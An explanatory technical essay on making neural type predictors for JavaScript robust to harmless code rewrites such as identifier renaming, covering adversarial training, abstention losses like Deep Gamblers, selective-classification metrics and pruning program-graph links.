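# Training code models to be robust on some inputs and to abstain on the rest

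## Type prediction, harmless rewrites and the option to abstain

The type of an expression is the kind of value it stands for, such as a number, a string of text or a boolean (true or false). Some languages make programmers write types down, but JavaScript does not, so an editor that offers completions or warnings has to work them out from the code. Editors traditionally do this with a static analyser, a program that uses rules handwritten by experts to examine code without running it. From about 2018, researchers also trained neural networks for the job. Each network is a classifier that takes a program and a position in it, assigns a probability to every type on a fixed list, and predicts the most probable one.

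Type-prediction networks do well on unedited code and much worse on the same code after trivial edits. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) trained five network architectures to predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript (JavaScript with optional type annotations). The networks got between 82.6% and 89.3% of the types right on unedited test programs, but the share that stayed correct throughout a search for edits that would cause errors was only 44.9% to 52.4%. To address this, Bielik and Vechev first let the network abstain, or return no prediction. Training then aims to keep the predictions it does make correct when the code is rewritten.

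### One snippet, one rename

Their running example is a few lines of JavaScript:

```
(hex, radix) => {
  v = parseInt(
    hex.substring(1),
    radix
  );
  red = v >> 16;
}
```

The function takes a colour code such as "#ff8800" and a number base. It drops the first character, converts the rest to an integer with the built-in `parseInt`, and shifts the result by 16 bits to get the red component. The snippet has twelve positions with a type to predict. The two occurrences of `hex` and the result of `substring` are strings, and the other nine are numbers.

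In the example, the network answers only when its certainty score reaches 0.9. It gives five answers, all correct: `v` (where the code assigns it), `parseInt`, `substring`, and the constants 1 and 16. It abstains on the rest, including both parameters.

Now a programmer renames `hex` to `color`, which doesn't change any types. Yet the network predicts that the parameter `color` is a number and the result of `substring` is a boolean, each with a score of 0.9. Its predictions for `v` and `parseInt` are still right, but their scores drop from 1.0 to 0.4 and 0.6. So at the same threshold of 0.9, one rename turns a correct answer into a wrong one (`substring`), an abstention into a wrong answer (the parameter), and two correct answers into abstentions (`v` and `parseInt`). The two lost answers are easy to overlook because the network doesn't output a wrong type in their place.

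Some large language models are sensitive to identifier names, as the small networks of 2020 were. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed identifiers in code and gave the code to models including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Performance generally fell as the names became uninformative and then misleading. A control experiment on type inference found a smaller effect where the surrounding code determines the type without the name. These models are more than two years old, so the study is weaker evidence that the newest models have the same sensitivity.

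### What makes a rewrite harmless

Renaming `hex` to `color` throughout is a semantics-preserving rewrite because the program behaves exactly as before. Changing `substring(1)` to `substring(42)` alters the program's behaviour. On a seven-character colour code, the new call returns an empty string, and `parseInt` then returns `NaN` ("not a number"). Every type in the snippet stays the same, though, because an empty string is still a string and `NaN` has type number in JavaScript. Such a rewrite is label-preserving, which means that the correct answer to the prediction task stays the same even if the program behaves differently.

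Label-preserving rewrites include all the semantics-preserving ones and many more. Bielik's talk on the same work, *Robust Models for Source Code* (2020), adds two other edits to the snippet. One replaces `radix` with `radix + 0`, and the other deletes `v =` so that the program discards the result of `parseInt`. The 2020 paper also lists new function parameters, extra arguments, dead code and swapped constants. Which rewrites preserve the label depends on the task. Changing `true` to `false` leaves the label unchanged in type prediction but could change it in bug detection.

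Renaming is also harmless only under certain conditions. The declaration and every use must change together, or the program breaks. The name must also be defined in the snippet. Renaming `parseInt`, for example, would remove the reference to the built-in function, and that reference is the reason to think that the result is a number. Shen and colleagues restrict their standard renaming to identifiers that the snippet defines, because the code may not show what a name defined elsewhere does.

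The wider class of label-preserving rewrites suits the application because an editor queries a type predictor each time the user changes the program, and users often change constants and arguments. Using these rewrites also takes little computation, since the original type remains correct. If an edit might alter the correct type, someone has to run an analyser or the program to find the new one.

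### Training on the worst rewrite

Standard training adjusts the network's parameters to make its average loss on the training examples small, where the loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Adversarial training makes the average loss small on the worst rewrite of each example instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \; \max_{\delta\subseteq\Delta(x)} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

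$D$ is the training set and $|D|$ its size, $x$ is a program together with a position in it, $y$ is the correct type at that position, and $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$. $\Delta(x)$ is the set of label-preserving edits available for $x$, and $x+\delta$ is the program after a sequence $\delta$ of those edits. The inner maximum finds the edits that worsen the prediction most, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters so that even those edits worsen it little.

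Bielik illustrates a training step in which `hex` can be renamed to `color`, `i` or `tmp`. The training procedure computes the loss for each rename and updates the network on the version of the program with the largest loss. Real programs allow far too many combinations to try them all, so Bielik and Vechev approximate the maximum by sampling 20 modifications per example during training. If the network may abstain, the loss $\ell$ also has to penalize abstaining.

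### Where the option to abstain comes from

Classifiers with a "reject option" are much older than neural models of code. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered machines for recognising printed characters, some corrupted by worn print or noise. Chow sought to minimise either the expected loss from the system's decisions or its error rate at a given rejection rate.

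Chow's rule minimizes a classifier's expected loss when it is allowed to abstain. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0, and an abstention $c$, where $c < 0.5$. If the most probable label has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the classifier should answer when $1-p < c$, or equivalently $p > 1-c$, and abstain otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where the classifier answers only if $p > 0.8$ and so makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96.

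However, the rule requires the true probabilities, which deep networks estimate badly. In the renamed snippet, for example, the score of 0.9 for "boolean" is above the threshold even though it is worthless.

Bielik and Vechev implement the option to abstain with a selection function $g_h$, which scores the model's certainty about an input, and a threshold $h$. The combined model $(f,g_h)$ returns the network's prediction $f(x)$ if the score $g_h(x)$ is at least $h$, and abstains otherwise.

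Raising $h$ produces fewer answers and, if the scores are any good, fewer mistakes among them. Two numbers describe the result: coverage, the share of all inputs on which the model answers, and the error rate on the inputs it answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define both as expectations over the distribution from which inputs come. Write $g(x)=1$ if the classifier answers and $g(x)=0$ if it abstains. Then

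$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}[g(X)],\qquad \text{error on answered inputs}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]},$$

with $\ell$ equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked how much coverage is possible if the classifier must never be wrong. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data and answers only where all of these rules agree. If the true rule is among the candidates, these answers are always correct. With a finite set of candidates, the upper bound on the share of abstentions shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, there may be no such guarantee. Even for linear classifiers, a learner that never errs must reject everything under some input distributions.

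A classifier that answers only when the surviving rules agree is guaranteed to be correct whenever it answers, even on inputs an attacker picked, so a label-preserving rewrite could never make it answer wrongly. The rewrite could still move an input to a place where the rules disagree, and the classifier would then abstain. A neural type predictor does not meet the assumptions behind this guarantee, so a rewrite could make it either abstain or answer wrongly.

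Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, distinguish rejecting an input because it is ambiguous, meaning several labels are plausible, from rejecting it because it is novel, meaning the training data had little or nothing similar. Both reasons apply to code. Renaming an identifier doesn't change the program's logic, but it can replace a familiar name with a rare one and make an easy input look novel.

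### Three scores and a model that never answers

Accuracy, as Bielik and Vechev define it, is the share of unmodified inputs that the model labels correctly:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and $D$ is now the test set. Taken literally, the formula divides by all inputs. The paper nevertheless reports 99.93% accuracy for a model that abstains on about 70% of them, and that figure only makes sense as accuracy on the inputs the model answers.

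Robustness is the share of inputs for which no rewrite produces a wrong answer:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{for all }\delta\subseteq\Delta(x):\ (f,g_h)(x+\delta)\in\{y,\text{abstain}\}\big]$$

In practice, "for all" covers only the rewrites tested, which numbered 1,300 per input in the 2020 evaluation. Leaving the input unchanged counts as a rewrite, so an input that the model gets wrong before any edit is not robust.

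Abstaining counts as success here. That is the usual convention in work on attacks against classifiers that may reject: *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) states it outright, with no error charged for rejecting a perturbed input. It is a sensible convention if wrong answers are the only harm. A programmer who wanted to know the type might disagree, and a stricter score is available:

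$$\text{robust coverage}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{for all }\delta\subseteq\Delta(x):\ (f,g_h)(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

Robust coverage is the share of all inputs that the model answers correctly under every tested rewrite, with abstaining counted as failure. Bielik and Vechev do not use the term, but they report how many inputs the model gets right before any rewrite and what fraction of those it gets right under every rewrite, which is enough to compute robust coverage.

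Three invented models each receive the same 100 inputs. Model A never abstains. It is right on 88 of the unmodified inputs, and on 50 of those it stays right under every rewrite. Model B answers 30 of the unmodified inputs, all correctly. On 25 of them it stays right under every rewrite, and on the other 5 some rewrite makes it abstain but none makes it answer wrongly. It abstains on the remaining 70 unmodified inputs, but on 2 of those some rewrite makes it answer wrongly. Model C always abstains.

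| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Accuracy on answered inputs | 88% | 100% | undefined |
| Robustness | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| Robust coverage | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Model C has the best robustness in the table but is useless. Model A has the worst robustness but twice the robust coverage of model B. Robustness and robust coverage are always equal for a model that never abstains, so the choice of which to report only matters when abstaining is allowed. Neither score replaces the other, because A can give a wrong answer on half of its inputs, and someone who acts on the answers without checking may well prefer B.

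The 5 inputs that B loses are cases of forced abstention, in which an attack rewrites an input so that the model abstains where it would have answered correctly. The same happened to `v` and `parseInt` in the renamed snippet. Robustness does not count these losses. Some scores count them in part. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), for example, penalizes a rejection according to how far the attacker changed the input. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes a related abuse by a model's operator, who lowers the model's confidence for chosen groups of users to deny them service under the pretence of uncertainty.

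### Why code gives good reasons to abstain

Bielik and Vechev offer two reasons, one stronger than the other. One is that program properties of this kind are usually undecidable, meaning that no algorithm returns the right answer for every program. Suppose a variable holds a number until some loop finishes and a string afterwards. Its type at the end depends on whether the loop ever finishes, which no general procedure can determine. Static analysers therefore approximate. A classifier that must name one type for every position has no comparable option.

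Undecidability cannot explain the networks' errors in their experiments, though, because the correct labels all came from the TypeScript compiler, a program that does finish. The compiler had more information than the networks. It used the programmers' type annotations, library specifications and all the files of a project, while the networks' input left out the annotations.

Missing context is the better reason to abstain. The `parseInt` snippet doesn't determine the type of `radix`, because a caller could pass the number 16 or the string "16", and JavaScript accepts both. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this by treating an incomplete fragment as the set of complete programs it could belong to. Its example is a C function that takes a record `s`, sets `p` to the record's field `a`, overwrites the record with zeros, and returns the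 first element of `p`. Whether the function always returns zero depends on how the record is defined. If `a` is an array stored inside the record, it does. If `a` is a pointer to memory elsewhere, the zeros never reach that memory and the function may return anything. The fragment doesn't include the record's definition, so neither answer is right on the fragment alone.

Abstaining is reasonable whenever the completions disagree, much as El-Yaniv and Wiener's classifier abstains where its candidate rules disagree. (Liu and colleagues instead try to construct a completion in which a reported bug occurs.) But somebody has to decide which completions count. Liu and colleagues' second example is an AI-generated report of a buffer overflow in cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. The report is wrong if the omitted functions behave as their names and conventions suggest, but right if they can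 have any definition that compiles. A type predictor that required agreement across every possible completion would hardly ever answer. It couldn't even predict the type of `hex.substring(1)`, since a caller could pass an object whose `substring` method returns a boolean.

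## A type predictor that learns to abstain

Bielik and Vechev's type predictor chooses among nine labels. Four are the primitive types string, number, boolean and void (the type of a call that returns nothing), four are functions that return one of these, and the ninth covers every other type. In a training log they published with their code, the ninth label is the correct answer at 138,736 of 223,912 positions. A network that always chose it would be right at 62% of those positions, so an accuracy in the eighties is less impressive than it looks.

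The network can abstain by predicting a tenth label, "abstain", which is the only change to its architecture. The training loss also changes. *Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method for image classifiers.

The network now outputs ten probabilities that sum to 1: $p_1,\dots,p_9$ for the types and $p_{\text{abstain}}$. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_i$, where $i$ is the correct label. The new loss is

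$$\ell = -\log\big(p_i\,o_i + p_{\text{abstain}}\big)$$

where $o_i$ is a constant weight for label $i$. The weight is normally the same for every label, so I drop the subscript in what follows and write $o$. The network's certainty score is the probability it puts on anything other than abstaining:

$$g_h(x) = 1 - p_{\text{abstain}}$$

If this score reaches the threshold $h$, the model returns the most probable of the nine types.

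### The loss as a bet

The formula is easier to understand as a bet on a horse race. A gambler splits money between nine horses, one for each type, and a reserve. Money on the winning horse comes back multiplied by $o$, money on the other horses is lost, and the reserve keeps its value. If the gambler bet a fraction $p_i$ on the winner and reserved a fraction $p_{\text{abstain}}$, the race multiplies the gambler's money by $p_i o + p_{\text{abstain}}$. Over many races these factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the money grows fastest in the long run when the average logarithm is largest. Each training example is a race, the program is what the gambler knows about the horses, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the factor for that race.

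How much should the gambler stake? Suppose only one label is worth betting on, the gambler believes it is correct with probability $q$, and the stake is a fraction $b$ of the money. The money grows by a factor of $1+b(o-1)$ if the label is correct and shrinks to $1-b$ if it isn't, so the expected logarithm is

$$W(b) = q\log\big(1+b(o-1)\big) + (1-q)\log(1-b).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

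$$\frac{q(o-1)}{1+b(o-1)} = \frac{1-q}{1-b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b^* = \frac{qo-1}{o-1}.$$

The best stake is positive only if $q > 1/o$. Below that, the gambler should keep everything in reserve.

Take $o=2$, and suppose the network justifiably assigns probability $q=0.9$ to the result of `parseInt` being a number. The best stake is $(1.8-1)/1 = 0.8$, so the network should put 0.8 on "number" and 0.2 on "abstain", which gives a certainty score of 0.8. Being right then multiplies the money by 1.8 and being wrong multiplies it by 0.2, for an average logarithm of about 0.37. Staking everything would double the money nine times out of ten, but the first mistake would wipe it out and make the loss infinite.

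If the best guess for another position has only $q=0.4$, the formula gives $(0.8-1)/1=-0.2$. A stake can't be negative, so the best stake is 0, and so is the certainty score. A higher payoff makes the network more likely to answer. With $o=4$, the same guess would justify a stake of $(1.6-1)/3=0.2$, provided no other label was worth a bet.

The break-even point is the threshold in Chow's rule, with $1/o$ in place of $1-c$. An abstention cost of $c = 0.2$ therefore corresponds to a payoff of $o = 1.25$.

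The one-label formula does not show a problem that matters for code. Suppose `radix` is equally likely to be a number or a string, and $o=3$. The gambler can stake half the money on each type and get back 1.5 times the total whichever wins, which is better than keeping it. The best strategy therefore reserves nothing, and the certainty score is 1.0 even though the two types are equally likely. With any payoff below 2, a belief of 0.5 is under the break-even point, so the gambler keeps the money. The payoff $o$ therefore has to be low for the model to abstain on positions that could be either of two types.

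Liu and colleagues prove that the best strategy never abstains if $o$ is larger than the number of labels, because spreading money evenly over all the labels always beats reserving it. They also prove that the best strategy always abstains if $o$ is below 1, because even a winning bet then loses money. For the type predictor, the useful values of $o$ lie between 1 and 9.

### Why a payoff of 1 is dangerous

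At $o=1$, a winning bet only returns its stake. The quantity inside the logarithm is $p_i + p_{\text{abstain}}$, which can't exceed 1, so the loss can't fall below zero. A network can reach zero loss on every example by setting $p_{\text{abstain}}=1$ regardless of the program. It then never makes a mistake, but it is as useless as model C in the earlier table.

A network that puts all its probability on the correct label also reaches a loss of zero, so there are useful solutions at $o=1$ as well. Which kind training finds depends on where it starts, and the derivative of the loss shows why. Let $S = p_i o + p_{\text{abstain}}$ be the factor by which one race multiplies the money, and let $z_{\text{abstain}}$ be the raw output that the network converts into $p_{\text{abstain}}$. Then

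$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{\text{abstain}}} = p_{\text{abstain}}\,\frac{S-1}{S}.$$

Training moves against the derivative, so it lowers the abstain output after a race in which the gambler made money ($S>1$) and raises it after a loss ($S<1$). At $o=1$ the gambler never makes money, so training never lowers the abstain output.

An untrained network might give each of its ten outputs a probability of 0.1. With $o=9$, $S = 9\times 0.1 + 0.1 = 1$, so the gambler breaks even, and shifting any probability towards the correct label raises $S$ above 1. With $o=2$, $S$ is 0.3, so every example pushes the network towards abstaining before it has learned anything about types.

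Liu and colleagues had this problem on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks trained from scratch with $o$ below 6.3 abstained on everything. To avoid this, they trained with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs (passes over the training data) and then switched to the new loss.

Bielik and Vechev instead lower the payoff $o$ gradually. They train at $o=9$, the number of labels, for a fixed number of epochs, reduce $o$ to 1 over another fixed number, and then keep training at 1 until the network stops improving. By the time $o$ gets close to 1, the network already puts most of its probability on the correct label wherever the type is easy to predict. At $o=1$, training pushes up the correct label and "abstain" in the ratio $p_i : p_{\text{abstain}}$. The network therefore tends to keep predicting at positions where it already gives the correct label a high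 probability, and to abstain where it already puts most of its probability on "abstain".

The payoff $o$ drops all the way to 1 only if the accuracy target is 100%. For lower targets it stops at $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is found by lowering the payoff until just before the network abstains on everything.

### Setting the threshold

Bielik and Vechev set the threshold $h$ after training, so that accuracy on the answered inputs matches the accuracy target. Suppose the highest certainty score among the wrong predictions is 0.87. A target of 1.00 then needs a threshold just above 0.87. A target of 0.99 allows a lower threshold, as long as no more than one in a hundred answers is wrong. With a target of 0, the model answers every input.

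A model can abstain without a tuned threshold. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the *Deep Gamblers* method as answering if $o$ times the top label's probability exceeds $p_{\text{abstain}}$. With $o=2$ and a bet on one label, the model answers when the stake is above one third, or equivalently when $q$ is above two thirds. But this fixed rule can't be adjusted to reach a particular accuracy, and a type predictor with a target of "no mistakes" needs that adjustment.

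### Searching for harmful rewrites

A threshold that gives perfect accuracy on a set of unmodified programs does not guarantee accuracy on the same programs after a rename. Adversarial training is meant to address this, and the option to abstain changes what the network must learn during that training.

In the renamed snippet, the network predicted "boolean" with a certainty score of 0.9 for a value that was a string. The correct label had a probability of at most 0.1, so the loss was at least $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. If the network had put 0.9 on "abstain" instead, the loss would have been about $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.1$. The network can therefore avoid most of the loss on a confusing rewrite without working out the right type. This is why Bielik and Vechev put abstention first. They argue that learning to abstain is easier than learning the correct label, and that learning the correct label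 for every input is infeasible in most practical tasks.

They group the rewrites into three families:

- Word substitution changes a single token, such as a constant or an operator.
- Word renaming changes the name of a variable, parameter, field or method.
- Sequence substitution changes the structure of the program. It can add dead code, reorder independent statements, or replace `radix` with `[radix, 7][0]`, which puts the value in an array and immediately reads it back.

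Structural rewrites are about 70 times slower than the other two. The network receives programs in batches, as arrays of numbers in which each name or constant has an index. To rename a variable, the training code just overwrites some of those indices, and one pass over the whole training set takes 0.1 seconds. A structural rewrite moves the positions around, so the code has to turn the arrays back into programs, edit them, and convert the results into arrays again, which takes 7 seconds per pass. In the log published by Bielik and Vechev, an ordinary training epoch of their LSTM, one of the five architectures, finishes in under 5 seconds.

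To approximate the worst rewrite, Bielik and Vechev use what they call a greedy search, though it is closer to random sampling. For each input, the procedure draws a rate $t$ from a normal distribution written $\mathcal{N}(0.1, 0.4)$, then edits each location in the program with probability $t$. If several edits are possible at a location, it picks one at random. The varying rate means that some rewrites touch a few places and others touch many. (Around 40% of draws from this distribution are negative, which would mean no edit at all. The paper doesn't explain how it handles those.)

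Training draws 20 new rewrites of each example every epoch. The evaluation searches up to 1,300 rewrites, 1,000 that only rename things and 300 that combine renaming with structural changes.

A better search would use the gradient of the loss to find the positions that most affect a prediction, and perhaps the most harmful new name. Yefet and colleagues were developing such attacks at the same time. Bielik and Vechev discuss this option but use random search in their experiments, partly because gradients can only guide the replacement of single values and give no obvious way to choose a new statement to insert.

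### What adversarial training achieves by itself

Bielik and Vechev first tested adversarial training on networks that always answer. They used 3,000 programs from popular GitHub projects, split equally between training, validation and testing. They kept each project within one split and removed near-duplicate files so that a network couldn't score well by memorizing its training code.

Two of the five architectures process a program as a sequence. One is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the program's elements one at a time, here both forward and backward. The other is DeepTyper, an earlier type predictor that adds a layer connecting all variables with the same name. The other three architectures (GCN, GGNN and GNT) are graph neural networks, which represent program elements as nodes and pass information along the links between them.

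| Architecture | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness, standard training | Robustness, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% | 87.5% | 44.9 ± 1.3% | 51.9 ± 1.3% |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% | 87.1% | 52.4 ± 1.2% | 55.1 ± 2.6% |
| GCN | 82.6% | 81.9% | 49.1 ± 1.1% | 49.3 ± 3.1% |
| GNT | 89.3% | 88.3% | 47.4 ± 1.0% | 50.0 ± 0.5% |
| GGNN | 86.7% | 86.1% | 52.1 ± 0.4% | 57.9 ± 1.5% |

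The figures are medians of three runs, with standard deviations for robustness. Adversarial training added between 0.2 and 7 points of robustness and lowered accuracy by about a point. The gains for the LSTM and GGNN clearly exceed the variation between runs. The GCN's gain of 0.2 points is indistinguishable from zero, and DeepTyper's 2.7 points are about the size of its standard deviation. Even the best of these networks can be made to give a wrong answer on more than 40% of inputs.

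The instructions in Bielik and Vechev's published code include a sample run that doesn't fit this table. In that run, robustness is only 4.19% for the LSTM with standard training and the same 1,300 rewrites, but their summary of saved results gives 44.95% for that architecture. The instructions don't explain the difference. I would treat the table as the result, since the summary matches it for all five architectures, but the standard LSTM might be much more fragile than the table suggests.

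Bielik and Vechev think adversarial training helps so little because the networks read too much code. A program can have hundreds of lines, and if the network reads all of them, an edit anywhere can affect every prediction. The number of possible edits is unlimited, and one discrete edit disturbs the network more than a slight change to a pixel disturbs an image classifier. They therefore delete links in the program graph so that most edits can't affect the prediction.

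This explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it. The LSTM reads the whole program, yet it gained the most. A simpler explanation is that 20 random rewrites may be too weak a training attack to prepare a network for 1,300. More rewrites per example, or a gradient-guided search for the renamings, might have closed some of the gap without changing the graph. These five comparisons can't distinguish between the two explanations.

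### Does abstention have to be learned?

A much simpler option is to train an ordinary network with cross-entropy and apply Chow's rule, abstaining when the network's highest probability falls below a threshold. This needs no extra label, payoff or annealing.

If the network's probabilities are accurate, no rule makes fewer errors at the same coverage than abstaining when the highest probability is below a threshold. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives conditions under which this rule is optimal in the Neyman–Pearson sense, meaning that no other rule keeps more of the correct answers while accepting the same share of the wrong ones.

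In the betting formula, when only one label is worth a bet, the best stake $(qo-1)/(o-1)$ rises with $q$. The stake and $q$ therefore rank inputs in the same order, and a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. With $o=2$, for example, answering when the certainty score is at least 0.8 is the same as answering when $q$ is at least 0.9. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal rejection score for given probabilities can be computed without training the network, and write that the real benefit of their loss is a better internal representation of the images.

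Their CIFAR-10 results fit that account. At 100% coverage, where neither network abstains, their network had an error rate of 6.12%, compared with 6.79% for an ordinary network with a threshold. This advantage can't come from better decisions about when to abstain. At 95% coverage, the error rates on the images each network answered were 3.49% and 4.55%, and at 70% coverage they were nearly equal, at 0.43% and 0.42%. The researchers also tried ignoring the learned abstain score and thresholding their network's highest probability instead. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this rejected almost exactly the same images as the learned score did. MNIST is very easy, so I wouldn't put much weight on that experiment alone.

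*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) lowered the CIFAR-10 error further, to 3.37% at 95% coverage and 1.93% at 90%, compared with 2.19% at 90% for the *Deep Gamblers* network. Its network also has an extra abstain class, but the paper attributes the improvement to another change in how the predictor learns, which is using the network's own predictions during training.

Feng and colleagues argued in 2023 that, in general, the best way to decide when a classifier should abstain is to use its ordinary classification scores. They reported that this gave better results than learned selection at every coverage and on every dataset they tried. They argued that methods that learn to abstain had done well because they happened to train better classifiers.

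Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found much the same in language models that answer factual questions. They compared TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, with the same starting model plus a confidence threshold. They set the threshold so that both answered the same share of questions, $c$, and then split the error rate on answered questions into parts:

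$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ measures how much training improved the answers. It is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ measures how well the system chooses when to abstain. It is the share of abstentions that fell on questions the starting model would have got wrong.

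Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, $G_{\text{dis}}$ was 84.29% for TruthRL. For the thresholded model, it was only 59.47% when the confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. It was 84.64% with semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how scattered the groups are. So with a good enough score, thresholding the untrained model worked as well as TruthRL for deciding when to abstain. TruthRL's remaining advantage was a 5.07% gain in $G_{\text{ans}}$. The thresholded model gained nothing there, since a threshold doesn't change any answers.

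In one of the nine cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the TriviaQA questions, both systems answered 72.7% of the time. TruthRL was wrong on 16.21% of its answers and the thresholded model on 22.11%, a difference of 5.9 points. Better answers lowered TruthRL's error rate by 6.1 points relative to the thresholded model, and slightly worse choices of when to abstain raised it by 0.2.

If the benefit comes from better answers, one could train for accuracy alone and add the threshold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this, using a small classifier on the model's internal activations to score confidence. At the same coverage, their method's mean error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where the gap was about 5 points. TruthRL was slightly ahead on average on the other two models. I read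 this as a simpler method tying with TruthRL on most models.

The threshold also gives better control over coverage. When Zhang and colleagues raised TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and further increases barely changed it. Lowering the payoff $o$ can cause a similar drop, so Bielik and Vechev have to stop just before the network abstains everywhere. Their system avoids the worst of this problem because it combines a learned score with an adjustable threshold. When a TruthRL model abstains, it gives no answer to recover, but the type predictor always computes probabilities for the nine types, so lowering $h$ recovers its answers.

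### Abstaining under attack

These comparisons measured errors on ordinary test inputs, not on inputs chosen by an attacker. For a simple threshold to do well on ordinary inputs, the confidence score only has to rank correct answers above wrong ones most of the time. But an attacker who can try 1,300 rewrites of a program needs only one for which the ranking fails, as it did in the renamed snippet. So a network with a simple threshold could match one that learns to abstain on unmodified code and still do much worse on rewritten code.

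The abstain label may not be what makes the type predictor robust. One could train an ordinary network on the worst rewrites with cross-entropy, then have it abstain whenever its highest probability falls below a threshold. Cross-entropy also penalizes confident mistakes, and on a position that is equally likely to be a number or a string, it pushes the network towards 0.5 for each, which any reasonable threshold would reject. Bielik and Vechev compare their system with networks that answer everywhere, and the robustness score puts those networks at a disadvantage. The informative comparison would be with an adversarially trained network, thresholded to the same coverage and attacked with the same rewrites. Without it, we can't tell how much of the robustness comes from learning to abstain.

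I see two reasons to expect some benefit from putting abstention into training. The first is that it could improve the predictor itself. With cross-entropy, a position where two types are equally likely has an average loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however long training lasts, and it keeps affecting the network's parameters. With the abstention loss and $o$ close to 1, the network can bring that loss to about zero by abstaining. The position then has almost no influence, and training can concentrate on types that the code does determine. This would be in line with what Feng and colleagues found.

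The other reason is specific to this system. When Bielik and Vechev delete links from the program graph, they require the network's loss to stay roughly the same. They argue that if the network had to answer everywhere, they would have to keep most of the links to meet this requirement. A threshold added after training would come too late to let them delete more.

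## Learning which parts of the program the model may read

An edit can't change a prediction if no information travels from the edited code to the position being predicted. Bielik and Vechev therefore turn the program into a graph, learn which links in the graph the type predictor needs, and delete the rest. They call this representation refinement.

### The program as a graph

The graph starts from the program's abstract syntax tree, which a compiler builds when it parses code. Each element of the program becomes a node with a syntactic type and often a value. In the `parseInt` snippet, the node for `hex` has the syntactic type "identifier" and the value `hex`, while the constant 16 is a "numeric literal" with the value 16. (Syntactic types describe the grammar of the code. They are not the types, such as string and number, that the network has to predict.)

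Three sorts of link connect the nodes:

- Syntax-tree links join each node to its parent and children, such as the call to `parseInt` and its two arguments.
- Last-usage links join uses of the same variable, such as the `v` that receives the result of `parseInt` and the `v` in `v >> 16`.
- Returns-to links join a return statement to the declaration of its function.

*Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2018) had already trained graph neural networks on program graphs to suggest variable names and to pick the right variable for a given place in the code.

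A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node, called its state. The initial state encodes the node's syntactic type and value. At every step, each node receives messages along its incoming links and updates its state. In a typical network, the update is

$$s_v^{(k+1)} = U\Big(s_v^{(k)},\ \sum_{u\to v} M\big(s_u^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

where $s_v^{(k)}$ is the state of node $v$ after $k$ steps, the sum runs over all nodes $u$ with a link to $v$, and $M$ and $U$ are functions that the network learns. After one step, a node's state depends on its neighbours. After two steps, it also depends on their neighbours. The network predicts a type from the final state of the node in question.

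If no path of links leads from $u$ to $v$, nothing at $u$ can affect the prediction at $v$, whatever $M$ and $U$ are. Deleting links is therefore stronger than training the network to give little weight to a piece of code. Links start out two-way, and refinement can delete one direction and keep the other.

### Choosing links without reading the whole program

Refinement should keep as few links as possible without making the predictions worse. Let $\alpha$ be the rule that deletes links, $\alpha(x)$ the program graph after deletion, and $|\alpha(x)|$ the number of links left. The problem is

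$$\min_{\alpha}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}|\alpha(x)| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f(\alpha(x)),y\big)\approx\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f(x),y\big).$$

The rule $\alpha$ must not itself depend on the whole program. If a second neural network read all the code to pick the links for the type predictor, renaming a distant variable could change those links and, through them, the prediction.

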